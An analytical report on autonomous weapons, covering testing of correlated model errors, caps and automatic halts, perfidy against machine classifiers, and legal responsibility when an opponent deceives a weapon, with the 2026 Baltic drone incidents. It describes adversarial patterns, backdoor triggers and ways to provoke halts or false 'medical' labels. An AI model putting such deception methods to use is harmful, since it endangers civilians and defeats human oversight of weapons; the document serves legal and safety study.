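Showing that two models rarely err together takes far more testing than showing that one rarely errs. As a rule of thumb, a test with no errors among n vehicles gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/n. Showing that one model errs on less than 1% of civilian vehicles therefore takes about 300 of them, and showing that two models err together on less than 0.01% takes about 30,000, or more if the testers photograph them all in the same weather. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when software must be as reliable as life-critical uses demand.

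Running both models on unlabelled footage and treating every agreement as correct finds errors that only one model makes, but counts every error they share as correct. Knight and Leveson describe a proposal to do the same with pairs of ordinary programs.

The other models in a mixed fleet may also be worse than the best one. Suppose the best available model wrongly attacks in 1% of engagements and the next three in 1.5%. A fleet divided equally among the four would make about 14 errors in 1,000 engagements instead of 10. The army would accept an average of four more wrong attacks per 1,000 engagements to have fewer days with many wrong attacks, and the previous section found little reason to make that trade unless those days have further consequences. Majority voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority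 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often agreed on a wrong one.

Mixing models also slows repair. One correction can remove a flaw from a uniform fleet, but a fleet with four models may have four sets of flaws, each appearing in only a quarter of the weapons. Developers would have less evidence about each set and would have to retrain and retest each model separately.

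### Staged release, caps and halts

Armies can also limit a mass failure without using different models. In a staged release, developers install a new model on, say, 50 of the 1,000 drones and wait before installing it on the rest. This works well against a flaw that appears immediately, like the one in CrowdStrike's update, but a short trial will probably miss a flaw with a rare trigger, for the same reason that testing does.

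A cap limits how many attacks a weapon or a fleet may make before a person reviews the results. For a fleet, a cap disrupts normal operations least when a failure would cause many more attacks than usual. For example, drones that normally attack 50 vehicles a day might attack 500 if snow made them label every van a tank. A cap of 60 would rarely interfere on an ordinary day, and would limit the drones to 60 attacks before a review whether snow or an enemy had caused the error. But it would not help if the drones made the usual number of attacks on the wrong vehicles, and a commander facing a real armoured offensive would want to lift it.

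Suppose a fleet makes 100 strikes an hour, and people review the footage of every tenth one, taking ten minutes each time. The fleet halts automatically if two of the last ten reviewed strikes were wrong. If every strike in a day went wrong, the review of the twentieth would trigger the halt. About 17 more strikes would happen during that review, so about 37 would go wrong instead of the day's full 1,000. With an ordinary error rate of 0.9%, this rule would stop the fleet needlessly on about one day in 15. The halt also needs a radio link to the drones. Without one, the army can only stop launching more.

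Halts work better if the system can compare two different models, since copies of one model give the same output for the same picture. Knight and Leveson describe two civilian systems from the 1980s that compared programs in this way. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs gave different results. An army could ground a fleet when its models disagree more often than they did in tests, but this would not reveal errors the models share.

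The aircraft had backup procedures for landing safely, and a train can wait at a red signal. A drone hunting tanks can usually hold its fire, though it will miss the chance to hit the target. If a battery defending a city against ballistic missiles stops firing, the people below are left unprotected. An enemy who learns that the fleet stops when its models disagree can also try to ground it on the morning of an attack by painting a few lorries to make the models disagree.

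## False signs of protection aimed at machines

An enemy can keep a drone from firing on a military lorry by confusing it with painted stripes, or by making it classify the lorry as an ambulance, which a weapon that obeys the law of war has to spare. The law forbids a soldier to kill by exploiting that kind of restraint in another soldier, which lawyers call perfidy. Lawyers disagree about whether it is still perfidy when only a machine is deceived. Deceiving a weapon into firing on civilians raises the separate question of who is responsible for their deaths.

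### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust that the law of war protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray that trust.

Suppose a unit wants to attack a roadblock and can choose between two tricks:

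| | Ruse | Perfidy |
|---|---|---|
| What the unit does | Puts inflatable tanks to the east and attacks from the west | Drives up in a van marked with a red cross and opens fire |
| What the defenders believe | The attack will come from the east | The law forbids them to shoot at the van |
| Does the belief concern legal protection? | No | Yes |
| Does the unit intend to betray it? | It intends to mislead, but about tactics only | Yes |
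| Result | Defenders die | Defenders die |
| Lawful? | Yes | No |

The ruse may kill more people than the false ambulance, but the latter is unlawful because the defenders died for obeying a rule that protects the wounded, and soldiers who hear about it will be more willing to fire on the next ambulance.

A lawful ruse can closely resemble perfidy. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, explain that a warship may approach under a false flag if it raises its own flag before firing. A crew that sends a distress signal and then attacks commits perfidy, because the enemy thinks he has a duty to rescue them.

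Perfidy can be committed without an emblem. The ICRC also lists pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. Misusing the red cross or a flag of truce breaks a separate rule in Article 38, even if nobody is hurt. In *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), Sean Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, gives the example of soldiers who carry a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. They misuse the flag but do not violate the ban on killing by perfidy.

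### Which kinds of harm count

Killing and wounding by perfidy are unlawful on every view, but states disagree about capture. Article 37 also prohibits capture by perfidy, while the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the statute of the International Criminal Court mention only killing and wounding. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* reports that the United States does not think customary law covers capture, while the ICRC thinks it does.

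In 2008 the Colombian government freed hostages from the FARC rebels by using a white helicopter and pretending that a humanitarian organisation was running the operation. Its forces also captured two rebels. Whether that was perfidy depends largely on whether the definition of perfidy includes capturing an enemy through such a deception.

No version of the rule covers the destruction of property. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik imagines soldiers whose patterned sunglasses make an autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff, so that they can walk up and destroy it. If nobody is in or near the tank, no one has died, and Price points out that armies seize objects rather than capture them. The soldiers have therefore not broken Article 37, however clear the deception. The article will cover less as machines more often face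 each other with no people nearby.

Whether Article 37 covers failed attempts is also disputed. Its text seems to require that the attack succeed, but according to the ICRC's commentary, the ban also covers unsuccessful attempts. It is therefore unclear whether using a false ambulance violates the ban if the defenders destroy it before it can fire.

### Whether only a person can be deceived

Price develops a case from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 book in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. An enemy sends malicious software, disguised as updates from the manufacturer, to the pacemakers of military officials. The pacemakers install it, malfunction on command and kill several officials, none of whom saw a message. Most of the experts thought this was perfidy, but a minority disagreed because, in their view, confidence "presupposes human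 involvement".

Price sides with the minority. Article 37 covers leading an adversary "to believe" something, and computers have no beliefs. Only people can be killed, injured or captured, so he takes "adversary" to mean a person. American law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

Price also thinks states should leave the rule as it is. The rule exists so that enemies can trust each other's offers to surrender and spare people whom the law protects, and deceiving a pacemaker doesn't make anyone less willing to accept a surrender. An army may lawfully use the enemy's passwords because everyone expects armies to guard them, and he thinks armies should guard their computers the same way. He adds that malware hides by resembling the mostly civilian software around it, so a ban on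 posing as civilian to a computer would outlaw most cyber weapons, and states would ignore it.

Price's reading still covers many weapons, because the deceived person need not be the victim. For example, a false offer of surrender by email may persuade a commander to send a unit into an ambush. If a drone's operator sees the label "ambulance" on a screen and calls off a strike, the enemy has deceived a person. But if the drone has lost its radio link and spares the vehicle by itself, the enemy has deceived nobody, so on Price's reading any killing that follows is not perfidy.

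Price discusses a similar oddity. The attack would be perfidy if the pacemaker's owner had to approve the false update on his phone, but not if the software accepted it automatically. He admits that the distinction seems arbitrary, but replies that the offence lies in deceiving people, and that the officials were lawful targets whom the enemy could have killed in other ways.

Two of his arguments are weaker for weapons than for pacemakers. A pacemaker accepts an update because it meets technical conditions unrelated to the law of war, whereas a drone that doesn't fire on anything labelled "ambulance" holds back because its makers programmed it to follow a legal duty. It is also fairly easy on a road to distinguish hiding a lorry under branches from painting a red cross on it, so a ban on false signs of protection would not outlaw every disguise. His argument from the wording of Article 37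 is unaffected, because neither drones nor pacemakers have beliefs.

### The uncrewed medical convoy

Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei defend the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). In their main case, a surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested road at dusk. The vehicles transmit humanitarian identification codes, move like an evacuation convoy and match entries in a register of protected vehicles, so the system labels the convoy medical and recommends leaving it alone. A second system, which controls the weapons, holds fire. The vehicles are uncrewed carriers, and minutes later they release attack drones that kill and injure the defenders.

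On Price's reading, this is not perfidy unless someone on the defending side saw the recommendation and believed it. White, Kwik and Velenczei think this should not be required. They argue that the law bans perfidy to keep signals of protection reliable, so that armies can safely respect them. A system that holds its fire because of such a signal has relied on it in the relevant sense, even though it has no beliefs, because its restraint carries out a decision its users made in advance.

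Their narrow definition requires one side to imitate a sign of protection, aim the imitation at the other side's recognition system, cause that system to hold back as the law requires, and use that restraint to harm people. The intent must belong to the people who designed or used the deceiving system. They leave open what to do about software that discovers such tricks without anyone intending it.

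Kwik seems to have changed his mind. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), he took the preliminary view that Article 37 refers to a human adversary and that machines merely execute their programming. The text of Article 37 has not changed since then, so the case for the functional reading rests mostly on the rule's purpose. A court that read a criminal prohibition strictly might still prefer Price's interpretation.

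### The compliance paradox

White and his co-authors rely most heavily on what they call the compliance paradox. The more reliably a weapon respects signs of protection such as the red cross, the more an enemy gains by faking them, because a weapon that ignores such signs cannot be tricked with them.

Suppose 50 real ambulances pass an automated defensive post each month, and the enemy starts sending carriers disguised as ambulances. Each carrier kills ten soldiers if the post lets it through. If the post spares every marked vehicle, the defenders lose ten soldiers a month when there is one carrier and a hundred when there are ten. With losses that high, some officers will want to remove the software that stops the post from firing on marked vehicles, which would also endanger the real ambulances.

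A legal ban is useful because it restrains armies that try to obey the law, though it does not save the hundred soldiers if the enemy ignores it. If the trick were lawful, those armies could use it routinely and would have to expect it from everyone, so each would have a reason to build weapons that give less weight to red crosses. That would defeat the purpose of training weapons to recognise them.

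Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, propose a simple system that would have this vulnerability. Added to ordinary weapons as well as autonomous ones, it would abort a strike ordered by a person if the weapon unexpectedly detected a red cross, a protected site or a surrender. They respond to the worry about false red crosses by saying that displaying one is perfidy under Article 37. That is true if a soldier is deceived, but their response assumes that deceiving a machine is also perfidy, and Price disagrees with White and his co-authors about that.

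Their practical answers are better. A new red cross is conspicuous, so an army could notice it and ask the Red Cross whether it is genuine. Because the system responds only to unexpected signs, a commander who established that a sign was false could still order the attack. These answers would work for a field hospital that stays in one place for weeks, but probably not for a convoy that will arrive in ten minutes and already matches a register.

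Sharing the software and its training pictures, as Scholz and Galliott also recommend, would let other armies find weaknesses and fix them. It would also help an enemy design a false sign. The team that built the turtle had full access to the classifier that labelled it a rifle.

### A pattern that only the machine reads as medical

The false convoy used signals that both sides understood. In a harder case, the carriers transmit what sounds like random noise, or are marked with a pattern that looks like dirt, and the enemy's classifier labels them "medical convoy". A person who inspected the carriers would find no claim to protection.

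White and his co-authors would still call this perfidy if the attacker deliberately caused the label and then exploited it, since the effect is the same as flying a false emblem. Their view is more plausible for the label "medical" than for any other label that makes a weapon hold its fire. A pattern that makes the classifier report an empty road works like camouflage. Henderson and his co-authors reason in this way about an underwater drone shaped like a fish, since an enemy who ignores it has not been led to believe that the law protects it.

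An army that deceives an enemy's targeting system may not know which label it has caused. Kwik (2024) distinguishes forcing a system to give a protected label from making it stop detecting soldiers, and notes that people trying to change an enemy system's output often can't see it. Suppose engineers test 200 patterns on a captured drone. If they can read its labels, they know whether the best pattern makes it label a lorry as an ambulance or a bush. If they can see only whether the drone attacks, they'll choose the same pattern without knowing why it works. Under a rule that required knowledge, an army could avoid a violation by not checking the labels. A rule that also covered recklessness would be harder to evade, but White and his co-authors leave that standard for later work.

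Intent would also be hard to prove. A state could claim that its learning system had found the signal by accident, and investigators would need access to that system and its design records to disprove this.

Price's comparison with passwords is strongest when a classifier labels a smear of dirt "medical". The army using it has a defect in its own equipment, and can retrain the classifier to ignore the smear without endangering real ambulances. It cannot safely ignore the convoy's codes, because real ambulances transmit the same ones. Price says emblems differ from passwords because they cannot work if armies conceal them or keep changing them. That reasoning supports legal protection for a public code that machines read, even if no person sees it. It gives less support to protecting an army from an accidental weakness that only its own classifier has.

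The difference narrows if the defenders do not know why their classifier failed. They may learn only that vehicles it labelled "medical" have killed their soldiers, and start ignoring the label. Real ambulances would then lose protection, even though the trick never used their emblem.

### Abusing a machine's restraint

A soldier who lets an ambulance through a roadblock risks his life for wounded enemies he has never met. Someone who uses that decision to kill him exploits his decency, which may be why people find perfidy so much more disgraceful than an ambush. A machine has no decency to exploit and does not risk its life.

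But the people behind the machine may have taken a risk like the soldier's. When the defenders set their post to spare ambulances, they accepted that a false one might get through, and in the convoy case they die because of that choice. They decided in advance for all ambulances, while the soldier decides about the one in front of him. That difference seems small to the people who are killed, and in both cases the attacker has exploited their respect for the law. If the post guards only empty vehicles, nobody has risked his life. The attacker then wrongs the defenders much less, and the main harm is that the sign becomes less trustworthy.

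False signs of protection could do more harm when aimed at machines than at soldiers. Human perfidy needs people willing to commit it, but an army can install a false signal on every carrier it owns and use it against every copy of the weapon it deceives. White and his co-authors report William Boothby's suggestion that machines may be harder to exploit in some ways because they feel no pity for the wounded. They reply that consistency is the danger, since an enemy can study a system that always follows the rule. A soldier might wonder why an ambulance has no driver, but a system would flag it only if someone had trained it to.

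The reaction to a false sign can also spread quickly. After a false ambulance kills soldiers at one roadblock, some units will become suspicious and others will go on letting ambulances through. But a software update could make every weapon in a fleet give less weight to red crosses on the same night.

### What real ambulances need

For now, medical units may need machines to recognise them more than they need protection from impostors. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, point out that soldiers often launch weapons from too far away to see an emblem at the point of impact. They propose emblems for medical units and wounded soldiers that sensors can detect at other frequencies. Machines can also read painted emblems, at least in good conditions. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows a standard detector finding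 the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital, but this is one demonstration, with no enemy trying to interfere.

Scholz and Galliott describe two ways an enemy could interfere with a weapon's recognition of the red cross. It could display a cross that the weapon's sensor detects but people cannot see, or add marks resembling weathering that stop software from recognising a real one. They doubt that one pattern could defeat a detector from every distance and angle and in every light, and cite an experiment in which detectors still recognised doctored stop signs. More recent attacks have fooled detectors, which weakens their argument.

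An emblem that a machine can detect from far away is also easy for an enemy to copy. Price proposes extending the ban on misusing emblems to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine. This would protect real ambulances better than Article 37 in one respect, because the ban applies even if nobody is killed, injured or captured. For example, soldiers would break it if they used a red cross visible only to sensors to walk up to an empty tank. He would also extend the ban to signs of protected status that appear authoritative, such as an ICRC email address. These could plausibly include the convoy's identification codes, but not obviously its other trick, moving like an evacuation, which imitates ambulances without using any sign that belongs to them.

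## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon kills civilians

Tricking a weapon into holding its fire mainly endangers the soldiers who rely on it, but tricking it into firing can endanger anyone nearby. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Jonathan Kwik imagines an army that makes the enemy's autonomous weapons classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that the weapons shoot at shoppers instead of the army's soldiers.

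Suppose the deployer sends six armed drones to stop a column of troops from crossing a bridge beside the market. The opponent's engineers have found a printed pattern that makes the drones' classifier label any bag carrying it a rifle, and traders working for the opponent have sold cheap handbags with that pattern all week. When the column moves, the drones attack the market and kill 14 people, and the column crosses. The deployer blames whoever made the bags. The opponent replies that it only printed the cloth and that the deployer's drones killed the shoppers. Kwik fears that if the law does not settle which of them was the attacker, each will deny responsibility and accuse the other, and neither will take the precautions that would have protected the shoppers.

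### What depends on being the attacker

Under Additional Protocol I, only an attacker has the full duties of precaution and proportionality. Other parties must still take constant care to spare civilians and direct their operations only against military targets. Kwik thinks these duties would forbid the opponent to use a pattern that would obviously make a weapon fire wildly in a crowded street. They would not require the opponent to weigh the likely deaths against the military gain, so in less obvious cases the shoppers' protection depends on whether selling the bags counts as an attack.

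The traditional answer favours the side that did the deceiving. Armies may lawfully deceive each other, and a bomb that misses because of a deception is still part of the attack by the side that dropped it. In one of Kwik's historical examples, false British intelligence during the Second World War led German crews to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect the real targets, not to have English homes destroyed.

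The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, and a pattern on a bag is not violent in itself. Lawyers faced the same difficulty with cyber operations, which consist only of data. Many states and the experts behind the Tallinn Manual now judge an operation by its effects and treat it as an attack if those conducting it intend or should expect it to cause death, injury or damage. On this reading, selling handbags with such a pattern can be an attack. It is still disputed how much the opponent must control, intend or foresee.

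### Responsibility that follows control

The Oslo Manual of 2020 sets out how an international group of experts thinks the law applies to new military technology, but it does not bind states. Under its Rule 45, a person who "wrests control of a weapon system" becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control he has and for how long. A hacker who takes over a drone and flies it into a market is therefore the attacker.

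The handbags give the opponent only partial control, because the drones still fly and search as the deployer programmed them to. According to Kwik, under the experts' commentary the opponent is responsible if it knowingly directs the weapon at a target or category of target it chooses, or if it intends the weapon to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the opponent merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, it may breach its duty of constant care, but the attacker's duties seem to stay with the deployer. While the two sides are still fighting for control, the experts thought it might be impossible to attribute responsibility to either.

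In the handbag case, the opponent arguably meets this test even if it only wanted to draw fire, because it chose which objects the drones would treat as rifles. If it instead hung banners around the market that made the classifier detect rifles in unpredictable places, it could foresee the deaths just as well. But it would not have chosen a category of target, so the deployer would remain the attacker. Under this test, a cruder trick could leave the opponent with less responsibility for the same deaths.

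The deployer is still responsible for whatever the opponent did not control. The bags affect a drone only while they are in its view, so the deployer is responsible for what the drone does before and afterwards, and for sending it to a bridge beside a market.

### Boothby's parry

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, thinks a defender who merely diverts an incoming weapon has not attacked anyone. He calls this a parry. Whoever fired the weapon began the violence, and the defender has not taken over the weapon to use it as his own. This view has practical appeal because a ship's crew with seconds to confuse an incoming missile has no time to check the coast behind the ship for villages.

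Boothby returned to the subject in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. He now writes, more tentatively, that it "may be difficult" to call mere deflection an attack, but that there is a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of a weapon and kills with it. He describes his remarks as preliminary and leaves open the many cases in between. The handbags are one such case, because they draw fire away from the opponent's troops, as a parry does, but also determine whom the drones shoot instead.

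If the handbags are a parry, the deployer keeps all the duties of an attacker. Boothby has also argued that the deployer must do everything feasible to keep its weapons robust against known kinds of interference that would make their use indiscriminate. He concedes that the difference between a parry and an attack depends on the defender's intent, which will often be hard to establish.

### Kwik's test of foreseeable harm

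Kwik asks instead whether the opponent could reasonably foresee that its trick would cause physical harm. He sorts tricks into five strategies according to what the opponent hopes to gain:

| Strategy | What the opponent wants | Example at the market | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The weapon strikes the deployer's own forces | The drones label the deployer's patrol as enemy soldiers | Yes |
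| Civilian false positive | The weapon kills civilians | The handbags, if sold to turn the town against the deployer | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The weapon wastes its fire on something, no matter what | The handbags, if sold to keep the drones away from the column | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | The weapon ignores the opponent's soldiers | Uniforms that the classifier does not detect | Usually not, because the weapon becomes less violent |
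| Random drop | The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Banners that lower the classifier's accuracy | Yes, if harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Tricking an enemy's weapon into identifying civilians as targets (a "civilian false positive") is a direct attack on civilians and may be a war crime. Kwik expects this tactic to tempt the weaker side in a war. A side with a printer could use it against an enemy whose weapons cost millions. When an army's drones kill villagers, the population may turn against that army, which may then have to withdraw a fleet that otherwise works well.

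In an agnostic false positive, the opponent tricks the drones into firing but does not care whether they hit a bus or a tree. Kwik considers this indifference irrelevant. If the opponent can foresee that some of the shots will hit civilians, it must weigh their deaths and take precautions like any attacker. It might, for example, put the pattern that deceives the drones on barrels in an empty field. It may lawfully turn the drones on the deployer's soldiers, but must still weigh the harm to civilians nearby.

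This goes further than the Oslo Manual, in which foresight alone does not make the opponent an attacker. Kwik's reason is that even a careful deployer often cannot detect such a pattern until its weapon reacts to it. If the attacker's duties stayed with the deployer, the only party that knew about the danger would not have to weigh it.

The difficulty is deciding how far ahead a person must foresee harm. In Kwik's example, an opponent corrupts a model so that it fires more readily, but the deployer will not use it for another month and may choose where to send it. Kwik thinks the harm is too uncertain for the opponent to weigh, although the opponent may still breach its duty of constant care. The deployer also has a month to test the model.

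A backdoor is the clearest case for holding the opponent responsible, because the opponent chooses both the trigger and when to display it. Kwik compares a backdoored model to soldiers whose instructors, secretly influenced by the enemy, taught them to rush to the centre of any room with a red carpet. Their commander would notice nothing until they entered such a room. If the whole fleet runs the same corrupted model, one trigger could briefly control all of it.

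Even when the opponent is the attacker, Kwik requires the deployer to monitor its weapons, step in when they unexpectedly endanger civilians, and make them resistant to deception. These duties cover only deceptions the deployer could foresee and identify. A deployer that trained its model on pictures of unknown origin is easier to fault than one whose enemy planted a backdoor despite careful checks. Keeping records also matters, because the opponent can remove the bags after the shooting, and probably only the deployer can examine what happened inside the drones.

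Kwik admits that a test based on what the opponent knew will be hard to apply afterward. He suggests inferring knowledge from the design of the trick, since a backdoor that makes drones fire at a chosen moment is hardly an accident. But such evidence is often missing or secret in war. He therefore expects his test to help mainly armies that want to obey the law and need to know which rules apply to them.

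### Two attacks at once

Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, argues in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) that both sides can be attackers. In his example, one state sends satellite-guided drones against the other's military headquarters. The defender jams their navigation, and one drone crashes into an apartment building. Nijs counts the jamming as an attack because the defender should expect it to destroy drones and perhaps harm civilians. He disagrees with Boothby, arguing that foreseeable harm is enough to make an operation an attack, even if the defender cannot control where the drones land.

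In ordinary air defence, a crew that shoots down a drone over a city carries out an attack, and must consider where the debris will fall. It would be odd if a crew that jammed the same drone and sent it into the city with its warhead intact had no such duty.

On Nijs's view, the defender has not directed an attack at the apartment building, but it must weigh the expected civilian harm against the benefit of stopping the drones. It must also use a defence that puts fewer people at risk, such as guns or lasers, if one is available. If the defender doesn't know whether the drones have backup navigation, the jamming may achieve nothing, so it justifies less civilian harm. Deliberately steering the drones into civilian buildings would be unlawful however useful it was.

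Nijs mentions AI deception only in passing, but his reasoning also applies to the market case. Selling the handbags would be the opponent's attack, and the drone mission would be a separate attack by the deployer. The deployer would still have all the duties of an attacker for its own mission. It would have to consider that a deceived drone may never reach the column, because a mission that is less likely to succeed justifies fewer civilian deaths. But it would not have to count the deaths that the opponent's attack caused, just as it would not have to count people killed by debris when the enemy shoots down its drones.

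The comparison with debris fits jamming better than it fits the handbags. Nijs cites Gillard's argument that an attacker may leave out harm caused by someone else's conduct, unless the harm results from the physical effects of the attack itself. The drones' own munitions kill the shoppers, so under that exception the deployer would seem to have to count their deaths.

The choice can decide whether the mission is lawful. Suppose the deployer expects its drones to kill one civilian through ordinary mistakes, and sees a one in ten chance that the opponent has prepared a trick that would kill 30 more. Counting the risk of the trick raises the expected deaths from one to four. If stopping the column justifies one death but not four, the law protects the shoppers only if it counts that risk.

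Nijs limits the problem by requiring the deployer to do what is feasible to protect its weapons against known interference, such as by adding a second navigation system. He suggests that a deployer that knows about the enemy's jamming and does nothing may be carrying out an indiscriminate attack.

If the opponent sold the bags only to draw fire but foresaw that shoppers would die, the four views compare as follows:

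| View | Who attacks the shoppers? | What the deployer still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo Manual | Arguably the opponent, because it chose handbags as the category of target | An attacker's full duties for whatever the opponent does not control |
| Boothby | Unclear, but not the opponent if the handbags are a parry | An attacker's full duties if they are a parry, and robustness against known interference |
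| Kwik | The opponent, because the deaths were foreseeable | Monitoring, intervention and resistance to deceptions it could foresee and identify |
| Nijs | The opponent, while the deployer carries out its own attack on the column | An attacker's full duties for its own attack, possibly without counting the deaths due to the trick, and robustness against known interference |

### Ukrainian drones in the Baltic states

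In 2026 several drones that Ukraine had probably launched at Russia came down in the Baltic states instead. These incidents are the closest real cases to the one Kwik describes, but they mainly involved interference with navigation, and nobody has shown that anyone fooled a classifier.

Jamming blocks satellite signals, so a drone either relies on its own motion sensors or crashes. Spoofing replaces the real signals with false ones. According to experts cited in Mediafax's *Letonia sugerează că tehnologiile rusești de bruiaj ar fi putut redirecționa dronele*, false timing signals can gradually shift a drone's path without the autopilot correcting it. Unlike jamming, spoofing can sometimes send a drone to chosen coordinates.

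*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, describes three crashes in March. A drone fell in Lithuania on 23 March, probably during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, one drone crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, without injuring anyone. OSW thinks those two may have been heading for the Russian port of Ust-Luga and that Russian electronic warfare probably diverted all three.

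On 7 May drones entered Latvia from Russia, and an oil depot in Rēzekne caught fire. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* lists four damaged tanks, all empty. The defence minister resigned, and the prime minister resigned after the governing coalition collapsed.

Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia was deliberately diverting the drones, while Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to launch attacks on St Petersburg, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) more cautiously describes the drones as apparently "redirected or disrupted" by Russian interference, and argues that Moscow uses the incidents to put pressure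 on the Baltic states. Russia could do that even if it had not meant to divert the drones there.

Later findings have not settled the question. In March the head of Estonia's security service called the Auvere wreckage Ukrainian, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Ukraine's Drone War Spills into NATO Territory* (2026). In October Estonian prosecutors closed the case because the drone was too badly destroyed to establish its origin, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. The security service had found no sign of a deliberate act against Estonia, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because there was so little wreckage to examine. Estonia had also closed an earlier case, about a drone that crashed in August 2025, because it could not obtain evidence from Russia.

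### Whether the drones mistook a Latvian depot for a Russian one

Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for uncrewed systems, suggested that onboard AI had led the drones to the depot, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). He noted that both drones had struck the same point. Long-range drones can search for the targets programmed into them, he said, and the tanks at the Latvian depot look like targets in Russia. The legal scholars Schmitt and Klonowska, writing in Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, suppose that Russian jamming may have forced the drones to rely on AI, which then mistook the depot for a Russian facility.

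Two drones hitting one depot would be a remarkable coincidence if both had lost their way, but deliberate spoofing towards the depot's coordinates could also explain it. It is also uncertain how many drones hit the depot. Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne* reports that two did, whereas Schmitt and Klonowska describe one hitting it and another crashing in a field. If only one did, Kairišs's main piece of evidence disappears. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Latvian officials had no direct confirmation of any explanation, and no published finding appears to have provided one since.

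Even if Kairišs is right, the classifier may have made no mistake. It would have correctly labelled the oil tanks, and the error would have been about which country they were in. As with the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia, a correct label would have been a poor guide to whether the weapon should strike. In the handbag case, the label itself is wrong.

### What Russia and Ukraine owe the Baltic states

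Schmitt and Klonowska analyse only Russia's responsibility, and mainly under the law between states rather than the rules on attacks. How much intent matters depends on the rule:

| Rule | Would Russia have broken it if the diversion was unintended? |
|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty | Yes, because its interference materially contributed to the drones' entry, even if nobody could have foreseen the effect |
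| Neutrality | Yes, in their view, because the effect was foreseeable, although they call it a close case |
| The ban on using force against another state | Arguably not, unless Russia consciously disregarded the danger |

They add that unintended damage would be hard to treat as the start of an armed conflict between Russia and a Baltic state. They also reject self-defence as an excuse for Russia, because Ukraine's strikes are a lawful response to Russia's invasion.

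AI on the drones would therefore not release Russia from responsibility for violating Latvian airspace, even if nobody could have predicted that the AI would choose the depot. The AI could matter more for the charge of using force, because Russia could argue that it had not foreseen a strike on any building in Latvia. That argument weakened with each incident. Schmitt and Klonowska think the crashes in March should have alerted Russian operators to the risk before May. At least four more drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia on the night of 10 to 11 November (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*).

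Ukraine could foresee the danger by then too. Its officials have apologised and offered to send experts to help protect Baltic airspace. On Nijs's view, it must also do what is feasible to make its drones robust against Russian interference. It could, for instance, program a drone to attack only inside Russia. But a spoofed drone may wrongly calculate that it is there, so it would need another way to check its position, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. Ukraine's right to defend itself may affect how much one can reasonably ask of it during a war, but people in Rēzekne are no less entitled to protection.

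### Whether the deceiver's guilt reduces the deployer's

Human shields raise a similar question about shared guilt. A commander who puts a family on the roof of an arms depot to deter an air strike commits a serious wrong. The other side must still call off the strike if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, and it must include the family in that count even though the enemy put them there. Article 51(8) of the Protocol sets out the general rule that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. Kwik applies the same principle to a deployer whose opponent deceives its weapons.

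The moral reason is that the family has done nothing to lose its protection from the pilot, and its claim against him does not weaken because somebody else has wronged it as well. One side's guilt does not reduce the other's, so a pilot who kills the family for a trivial military gain can be fully to blame alongside the man who put them there. But if the family's relatives are owed a fixed sum in compensation, whatever one side pays reduces what the other has to pay.

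The comparison is limited because the pilot knows about the family, while the deployer may not know about the handbags. The law on shields therefore supports the view that the opponent's guilt does not cancel any guilt of the deployer's, but it does not support the view that the deployer is guilty. A deployer that took reasonable care might be excused for the same reason as a soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

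To separate the two questions, suppose there is no deceiver. A clothing factory happens to print the same pattern on its bags, and the drones kill the same 14 shoppers. The deployer has the same knowledge and has taken the same precautions, so any guilt it has is the same in both cases. When an opponent causes the error, the opponent's guilt is added to whatever guilt the deployer has and does not reduce it.

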